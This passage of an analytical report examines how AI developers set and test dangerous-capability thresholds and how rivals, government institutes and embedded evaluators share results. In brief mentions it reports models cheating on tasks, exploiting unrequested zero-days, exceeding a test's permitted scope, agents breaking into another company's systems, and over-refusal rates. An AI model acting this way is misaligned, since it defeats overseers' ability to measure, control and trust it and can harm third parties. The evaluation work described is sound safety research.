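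Developers can make fairer comparisons if they also share their methods. Gupta and colleagues complain that uplift studies are hard to compare because the studies define non-experts, threats and success differently. But if every developer adopts the same software, questions and scoring rule, they will also share any flaws in them, which raises ρ in the formula. ARC Prize addresses this by reporting results from both harnesses and labeling them clearly. Developers could likewise run one common test for comparison and add others that differ as much as possible in how they bring out a model's abilities.

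Raw records let outsiders find errors that everyone else has inherited. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the count of 56 only because they had the participants' notebooks, and METR could calculate three time horizons because it could see which successes involved cheating. Access to the model itself lets outsiders do more. They can try different prompts and software, and may find an ability that the developer's staff missed.

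None of this does much to reduce the second unknown unless the parties also share evidence that links scores to harm. Developers that cite the 2025 laboratory trial all rely on the same nine successful participants, so their agreement adds little evidence. More trials with different tasks, different people and newer models would help more. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, because four leading models came out during the 2025 trial. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies could share the cost, and including another model would be straightforward once the participants were in place.

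## Where developers say danger begins

Developers can't put off every decision until better trials exist, so the leading ones have defined in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous. Two companies can still disagree about whether the same model has reached that level. More testing helps if they interpret the evidence differently, but not if they have set different thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, down from four in the original version of December 2023. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own levels and reports its judgments about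 them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about the testing of a new model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | CB-1: gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon |
| Upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help if connected to the right equipment | CB-2: can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

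The lower levels are almost the same, but the upper ones differ in who is using the model. OpenAI's Critical level describes an expert who becomes more capable, while Anthropic's CB-2 describes a group that has no such expert and uses the model in place of one. If a well-funded group had a laboratory and competent technicians but no leading virologist, a model that supplied the missing judgement would reach CB-2, but it would be Critical only if one of the technicians counted as an expert. A model that made a known virus by controlling laboratory robots would be Critical but might not reach CB-2, because the weapon wouldn't be new.

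OpenAI compares the help that novices get from a model with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the previous one, find only a small improvement every time, and never conclude that a model had reached the danger threshold. But OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

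Google DeepMind defined its levels by expected harm in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low or medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks is similar. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do, so a capability test alone can't establish it.

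Evidence for the upper levels is hard to interpret even when tests involve experts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

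According to Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report on any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2.

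The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can see the scores rise from model to model but can't tell how close they are to that threshold.

### Cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

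OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time to GPT-6 Astra and published its reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had asked it to find.

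Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was Critical.

That conclusion still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and flaws of "all severity levels", but the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many". A stricter reader could have waited for more examples, but the model had already broken into software whose developers work hard to protect it.

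Anthropic's scaling policy had no formal danger level for cyberattacks when the company rewrote it in February 2026. In its June system card, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with its own earlier models. Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI couldn't tell from this comparison whether Mythos 5 would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical.

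### Automated AI research

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of that, OpenAI would accept either a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would be an early sign, or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

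Anthropic sets a lower threshold for the pace of AI progress. It asks whether a model could substitute for its research staff and whether AI has caused a "dramatic" acceleration, using a sustained doubling of that pace as the benchmark. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition.

OpenAI's example of one generation of progress is the improvement from its o1 model to o3, which it says would take four weeks at the Critical pace. The same improvement would therefore take 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and 10 weeks if that pace doubled. A company that did it in seven weeks would have more than doubled the 2024 pace but would still be well short of OpenAI's Critical pace. The two companies could therefore agree on the pace of research and still disagree about whether it had become dangerous.

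According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close in ability. Faster research work also may not speed up progress by the same amount, since experiments still need computing power. But if the estimate does apply, whether Anthropic has reached a doubling depends on how sure it has to be.

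### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

A developer can wait to act until tests show that a model is dangerous, or act unless tests show that it isn't. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level T, and a test measures its capability as m, plus or minus e.

- Danger has been shown if m − e ≥ T.
- Danger cannot be ruled out if m + e ≥ T.

If T is 100, these are the lowest scores at which each rule applies:

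| Margin of error | Danger cannot be ruled out | Danger has been shown |
|---|---|---|
| ±30 | 70 | 130 |
| ±10 | 90 | 110 |
| ±2 | 98 | 102 |

When a test is poor, the choice of rule matters more than almost anything about the model. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, the plausible effects of AI ranged from making novices less likely to succeed to more than doubling their chances. If a company had defined danger as a doubling of novices' chances of success, the trial would neither have shown danger nor ruled it out.

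The rules also give developers different reasons to test. A company that acts only on proof of danger can gain time by testing badly, because a wide margin of error makes proof harder. A company that must act unless it can rule out danger has a reason to improve its tests. It could still cheat by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities, which would lower m itself. OpenAI says it treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but outsiders can't easily check how much it allows for abilities the tests missed.

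OpenAI has used several standards of proof. In December 2025 it was already planning "as though each new model could reach 'high'" in cyber, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it immediately tightened security. The finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days later, and a rule that required proof would not have obliged OpenAI to act before then.

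Anthropic's wording has changed in a similar way. In June and July, it wrote that it would "treat" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, but in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had them. It seems to require more evidence before acting at CB-2, since it has repeatedly decided that a model fell short while admitting uncertainty. That uncertainty might have been enough to put a model at CB-2 if the threshold applied whenever Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

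Developers can also place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November, the company required a safety review and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before a model could advance from one stage to the next. Under this system, uncertainty about a model's abilities delays the model, and the size of the delay depends on how convincing the safety case must be. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the 2025 framework for not specifying the level of assurance its safeguards needed, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

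Developers can also set a lower line that warns them before a model reaches the dangerous one. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that separates "red lines", which models must not cross, from "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. Google DeepMind similarly uses alert thresholds in its tests. If a company sets the lower line far enough below the dangerous one, it has time to wait for stronger evidence that a model has reached the lower one.

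### Attempts to agree on one line

The companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to define intolerable risks, but each could choose its own definition. Later that year, Holden Karnofsky proposed more specific "tripwire capabilities" in a sketch for the Carnegie Endowment. One was the ability to advise a novice on making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. He suggested testing for each tripwire with tasks so hard that a model that failed them would probably lack the dangerous ability.

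The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, but lets them decide where to set most of the thresholds. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it would comply with the code and a Californian law, and still based its approach on its own Preparedness Framework. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, found that companies' frameworks still differed in the risks they covered and in how they defined their thresholds.

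In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, a tester records the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaging over N tokens gives:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

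Better predictions give a lower score. The last column below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability a model assigned to the right token, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or expected stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
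| Stage at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a capability level that none will pass until they can monitor models well enough. One way to improve monitoring would be to find a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He doesn't claim to know what dangers models would pose at that level. It wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at earlier scores, and he admits that developers may not be testing for the abilities that will appear next.

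The measure has weaknesses, most of which Pachocki lists himself. OpenAI calculated the scores on its own internal code, so other companies can't repeat the test. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable without improving its score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it could bring large gains in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. It noted that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

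Even a perfect score would measure only the model. Developers could still agree to stop at 0.70, and everyone would know exactly where the line was. But in the games, falling one chip short of a known threshold brought disaster, whereas a developer that reached 0.69 might suffer no harm and gain a lead over its rivals. Developers could use an agreed line to see when someone had broken a promise, but the line alone wouldn't give them a reason to keep it.

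In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legislation the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his principles would allow the training or use of a model to be blocked if its capabilities had passed certain limits without matching safeguards, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Some politicians want to go further, including the American congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A court or regulator would have to decide which systems fit that description.

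### What more testing can settle

AI developers know neither the full range of possible thresholds nor the odds of each, which is worse than threshold ambiguity. Part of their disagreement is also about definitions, such as whether "dramatic" should mean twice or five times the usual pace, which no experiment can settle.

One way to separate these problems is to imagine that two companies share all their evidence and ask what they would still disagree about.

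| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Can Astra find zero-days in ten other well-protected systems? | More tests of the model |
| Would a novice with AI help be more likely to cause an outbreak? | Trials and evidence from real incidents, though only partly |
| Should the line depend on what a novice or an expert could do? | A decision about which danger to guard against |
| How many expected deaths are too many? | A judgement about acceptable risk |
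| Must a developer prove danger or rule it out? | A rule agreed in advance |

The last three questions could be settled without testing another model, but they aren't easy. Each company has a reason to prefer a definition of danger that its own models don't yet meet. Evidence can still inform these decisions. For example, if trials showed that experts gained far more from AI than novices did, developers would have a better reason to define danger by what experts could do with it.

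### The case for different or vague lines

If all developers use the same definition of danger, they can all make the same mistake. For example, if they watch only for models that help novices, they may all miss one that makes experts much more dangerous. Companies with different definitions are less likely to overlook the same danger, just as different tests are less likely to share the same error. Companies can also game a precise threshold. A company might train a model to score just below it, or stop improving a test that its next model would fail.

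Vagueness also leaves room for judgement. OpenAI makes its decisions through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it could consider more than Astra's perfect score when it suspected that the test had leaked into the training data. It expects any shared standard to need some judgement too.

But the company that makes this judgement also loses money if it finds its own model dangerous. Rivals can't check a verdict if they don't know what would have changed it, so they can't be sure that the company would ever stop. Vague levels are also easy to pass gradually. Mowshowitz fears that each Claude model will look only modestly better than the last, and doubts that Anthropic's method will catch the decisive change in advance.

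Developers can keep much of the benefit of diversity by using different tests for the same definition. They could also agree on a minimum and let any company be stricter. Amodei proposes a similar arrangement for American law, with federal requirements that states could exceed. Companies under competitive pressure might do no more than the minimum, but their rivals would at least know what to expect. The easiest capability to start with would be helping novices with known biological and chemical weapons, where OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 already nearly match. They would mainly have to agree on a baseline, a test and how sure they need to be.

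## Who tests whose models, and what is shared

Even if two companies agreed on a baseline, a test and a standard of proof, each would still have to trust what the other reported about its own model. They could avoid this by testing each other's models, or by having a government institute or an independent evaluator test both. Companies have tried all three approaches, but the outside testers who see the most can often share only part of what they learn with a company's rivals.

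### Rivals testing each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested two of its own models and four OpenAI models, which it accessed through the interface OpenAI offers to outside developers. Both companies relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests, but Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results, then published them on the same day in August.

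Most of the tests measured how models tend to behave, not what they can do. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious crimes. Such findings don't show how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. They also couldn't delay a release, because all the models were already public. OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, before the results came out.

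OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests each made the other company's models look overcautious. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts, more than o3 and o4-mini did. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused without good reason most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's tests asked for facts, while Anthropic's put models in unusual scenarios where they had little reason to refuse.

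Grading mistakes also affected the results. OpenAI used software to grade how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. In one test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for the software's mistakes. OpenAI thought standard testing software would make such exercises easier to repeat, and that government institutes could be particularly helpful with this.

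### One test for several developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests some companies' models before launch. In two years it studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI isn't a regulator, so a worrying result doesn't stop a release by itself. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release, according to Feiner's *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*.

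When one institute tests rival companies' models, they all face the same task under the same rules. In AISI's The Last Ones, for example, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a whole simulated company network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, from its May report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

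| Model | Developer | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April report | Anthropic | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April report | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | OpenAI | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | OpenAI | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | Anthropic | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, and GPT-5.5 did about as well in its first test. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both see that their strongest models performed similarly on this test, and each knew the other could see it.

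Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Two equally capable models would score at least as far apart as 3 and 6 out of 10 about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). There is other evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. It solved a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never solved that network. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably when it tests a later version of the same model, so a company that reports a score should state which version it tested.

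The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It also warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours, and the median was about 15.

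GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. A model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would do that less than one time in twenty, so the newest test already leaves little room to measure further improvement.

The results could overstate or understate what the models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that there were no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also thought larger budgets, better software or human guidance could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British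 company networks without human help.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and AISI's result gives some independent reason to take that rating seriously. But AISI had reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It planned to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare Anthropic's latest models with OpenAI's.

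AISI also knows more about rival companies than it makes public. In August, it told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test in 19 cases. OpenAI disclosed that two of the cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed the rest to models from "another lab". It didn't name the lab, so readers of its account couldn't compare the two companies' models as AISI could.

### What institutes learned by testing together

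AISI belongs to an international group of government bodies founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

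In 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran their first joint exercise, testing one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The network reported that the testers documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They also had to debug code together. Their published findings were mainly about how to run joint tests, not how well the model did.

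The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Testing in several languages makes results harder to reproduce, because both the model's behavior and the grading may vary by language. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but appears to answer it in Swahili. The safeguard may be weaker in Swahili, or the grader may have misread the answer. To find out which, testers would need fluent speakers to check a sample of the grades in each language. A company that tests only in English would not discover either problem.

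The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members divided up the work, and the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

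These exercises were meant to improve tests, so they gave members no power to delay a release. They do help one government judge another's results. If Japan's institute knows how AISI runs a test, it can rely on a British result without repeating all the work.

### Testing without exchange

China was not a founding member of the network, but AISI has tested Chinese models. It can do so because some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run them.

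In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, ending up about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taking its other cyber tests into account, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best models with private weights, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

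Chinese developers can read these results, and Western developers can read the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. But there appears to be no public record of Chinese and Western institutes running a joint test or exchanging unpublished methods or results. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is for incidents. AISI can't download a Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

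If Western companies alone shared their evidence and stopped at an agreed line, Chinese developers might reach the same line within months. The Chinese developers would know the published Western scores, but Western companies would have no assurance that those developers interpreted the scores the same way or planned to stop.

### A private channel between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and "capabilities of concern". Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company that finds one in its own model can therefore tell the other members without telling the public.

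The sharing is voluntary. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, described the channel as private in testimony in June (Meserole, 2026), although the Forum also publishes some material about capabilities and risks on its website. Outsiders can't easily check whether members report dangerous capabilities promptly or wait until a model is on sale. The agreement covers only information, so members gain no say over each other's releases.

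A company may also brief a government about a new capability or early test results. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that such exchanges may be informal and depend on what both sides agree is useful. A government that hears from one company this way can't assume that the others have found nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside tester who sees only the finished model may be too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

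METR had already done something similar for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. This was more access than Anthropic and OpenAI had given each other in 2025. Each company received a private report about itself. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control.

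In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

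OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts | Terms not given |
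| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how an evaluator can find something but be unable to prove it to others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When evidence is left out, a rival would have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing all the support for it.

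Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled external auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even after Altman had publicly promised far more.

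None of the four is reported to have a veto over a release. However, OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases, which it now requires before a model can move to the next stage. A bad finding could therefore delay the model if it weakened OpenAI's argument that the model was safe enough.

### Audits required by law

According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four evaluations checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require such a check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the preceding year.

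Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't require independent audits.

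The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and the law firm Akerman points out that the law doesn't let Illinois decide which models are acceptable. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, while one with a stricter framework could fail even if its model is safer. The audits are annual, so one may come months after a model's release. They could still help rivals trust each other by giving each company better evidence that the others are keeping their promises.

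### What rivals can all see

For a shared evaluation to work like a public announcement, each developer must know the result and know that the others have it too. Here is a rough ranking of the arrangements by how much they make common knowledge among rival developers:

| Arrangement | Methods | Scores or findings | Raw transcripts | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic and OpenAI's exercise | Public descriptions | Public | Public excerpts | Each other's public models |
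| 2. AISI's own tests | Public descriptions | Public when AISI reports them | AISI | AISI, sometimes before launch |
| 3. METR and embedded evaluators | Partly public | Partly public | Evaluators, within agreed limits | Evaluators, including some internal models |
| 4. International network | Shared among members, with lessons published | Less prominent than methods | Participating institutes | Participating institutes |
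| 5. Illinois audits, from 2028 | Rules set by law | Public reports on compliance | Auditors, as needed | Not the purpose |
| 6. Frontier Model Forum | Members, if they choose | Members, if they choose | No known duty to share | No known duty to share |

The 2025 exercise comes first because rivals could examine each other's models directly and everyone could read excerpts from the conversations. But AISI's tests are more useful for finding where AI becomes dangerous, because they measure dangerous abilities and cover newer models. Embedded evaluators have the deepest access, but rivals learn only what the evaluators can publish.

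METR's private reports don't create common knowledge, because each company sees only the report about itself. METR could create it by publishing the same measurement for all four companies, without revealing how any of them built its model.

The Forum's members could gain common knowledge of one another's scores without publishing anything if each ran the same test and sent its score to all the others. Governments and developers outside the Forum would not be part of this exchange, so a member that slowed down would still have to guess what those developers had found.

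## Forecasts as advance notice

If all the leading developers exchanged test scores, they would know how capable each other's models were, but not how soon a dangerous one might arrive. They also need to estimate that to start on safeguards in time. The simplest way is to measure how fast scores have been rising and assume they will keep rising at the same pace.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose a capability doubles every d days. The best model is now at level H, and danger begins at level H*.

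1. The capability has to grow by a factor of H*/H.
2. The number of doublings in that factor is log₂(H*/H). An eightfold rise takes three doublings, for example, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
3. Each doubling takes d days, so:

Time left = d × log₂(H*/H)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50 per cent time horizon, depending on how far back the trend line starts. A tenfold rise takes about 3.32 doublings. The last column below is for a case where danger begins at ten times today's level and a developer starts a 365-day project today to protect its model weights.

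| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | When the project finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 653 days | 288 days early |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 435 days | 70 days early |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 294 days | 71 days late |

The choice of starting year matters more here than statistical error. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so a tenfold rise would take 355 to 535 days.

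Small errors in the latest score matter even less. Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope of the trend more than the current point on it, and that it doesn't matter whether a model's true time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. By the formula, that difference amounts to 37 days at the fastest of the three paces and 82 at the slowest. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed at least 24-fold depending on how METR counted cheating, and an error of that size amounts to more than a year even at the fastest pace.

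Nobody knows H* either. Suppose danger could begin anywhere from 4 to 64 times today's level, which is two to six doublings away:

| Doubling time | If danger begins at 4 times today's level | If it begins at 64 times |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 393 days | 1,179 days |
| 130.8 days | 262 days | 785 days |
| 88.6 days | 177 days | 532 days |

The time left could then be anything from six months to more than three years. For a given doubling time d, the gap between the earliest and latest dates is d × log₂(highest threshold/lowest threshold). This gap does not depend on H, so a better test of today's model would move both dates by the same amount. Only evidence about where danger begins can narrow the gap. Until they have that evidence, developers who want to be safe should plan for the earliest date, 177 days away.

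Even that date is based on a constant pace. According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter published on 30 November that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably in 2027, though they didn't know when or by how much. If the first doubling took 130.8 days and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, a tenfold rise would take about 385 days instead of 435.

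### How the forecasts have turned out

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A tenfold increase would take about 27 months at the earlier rate and 16 at the later one, so the expected notice fell by 11 months between the two estimates.

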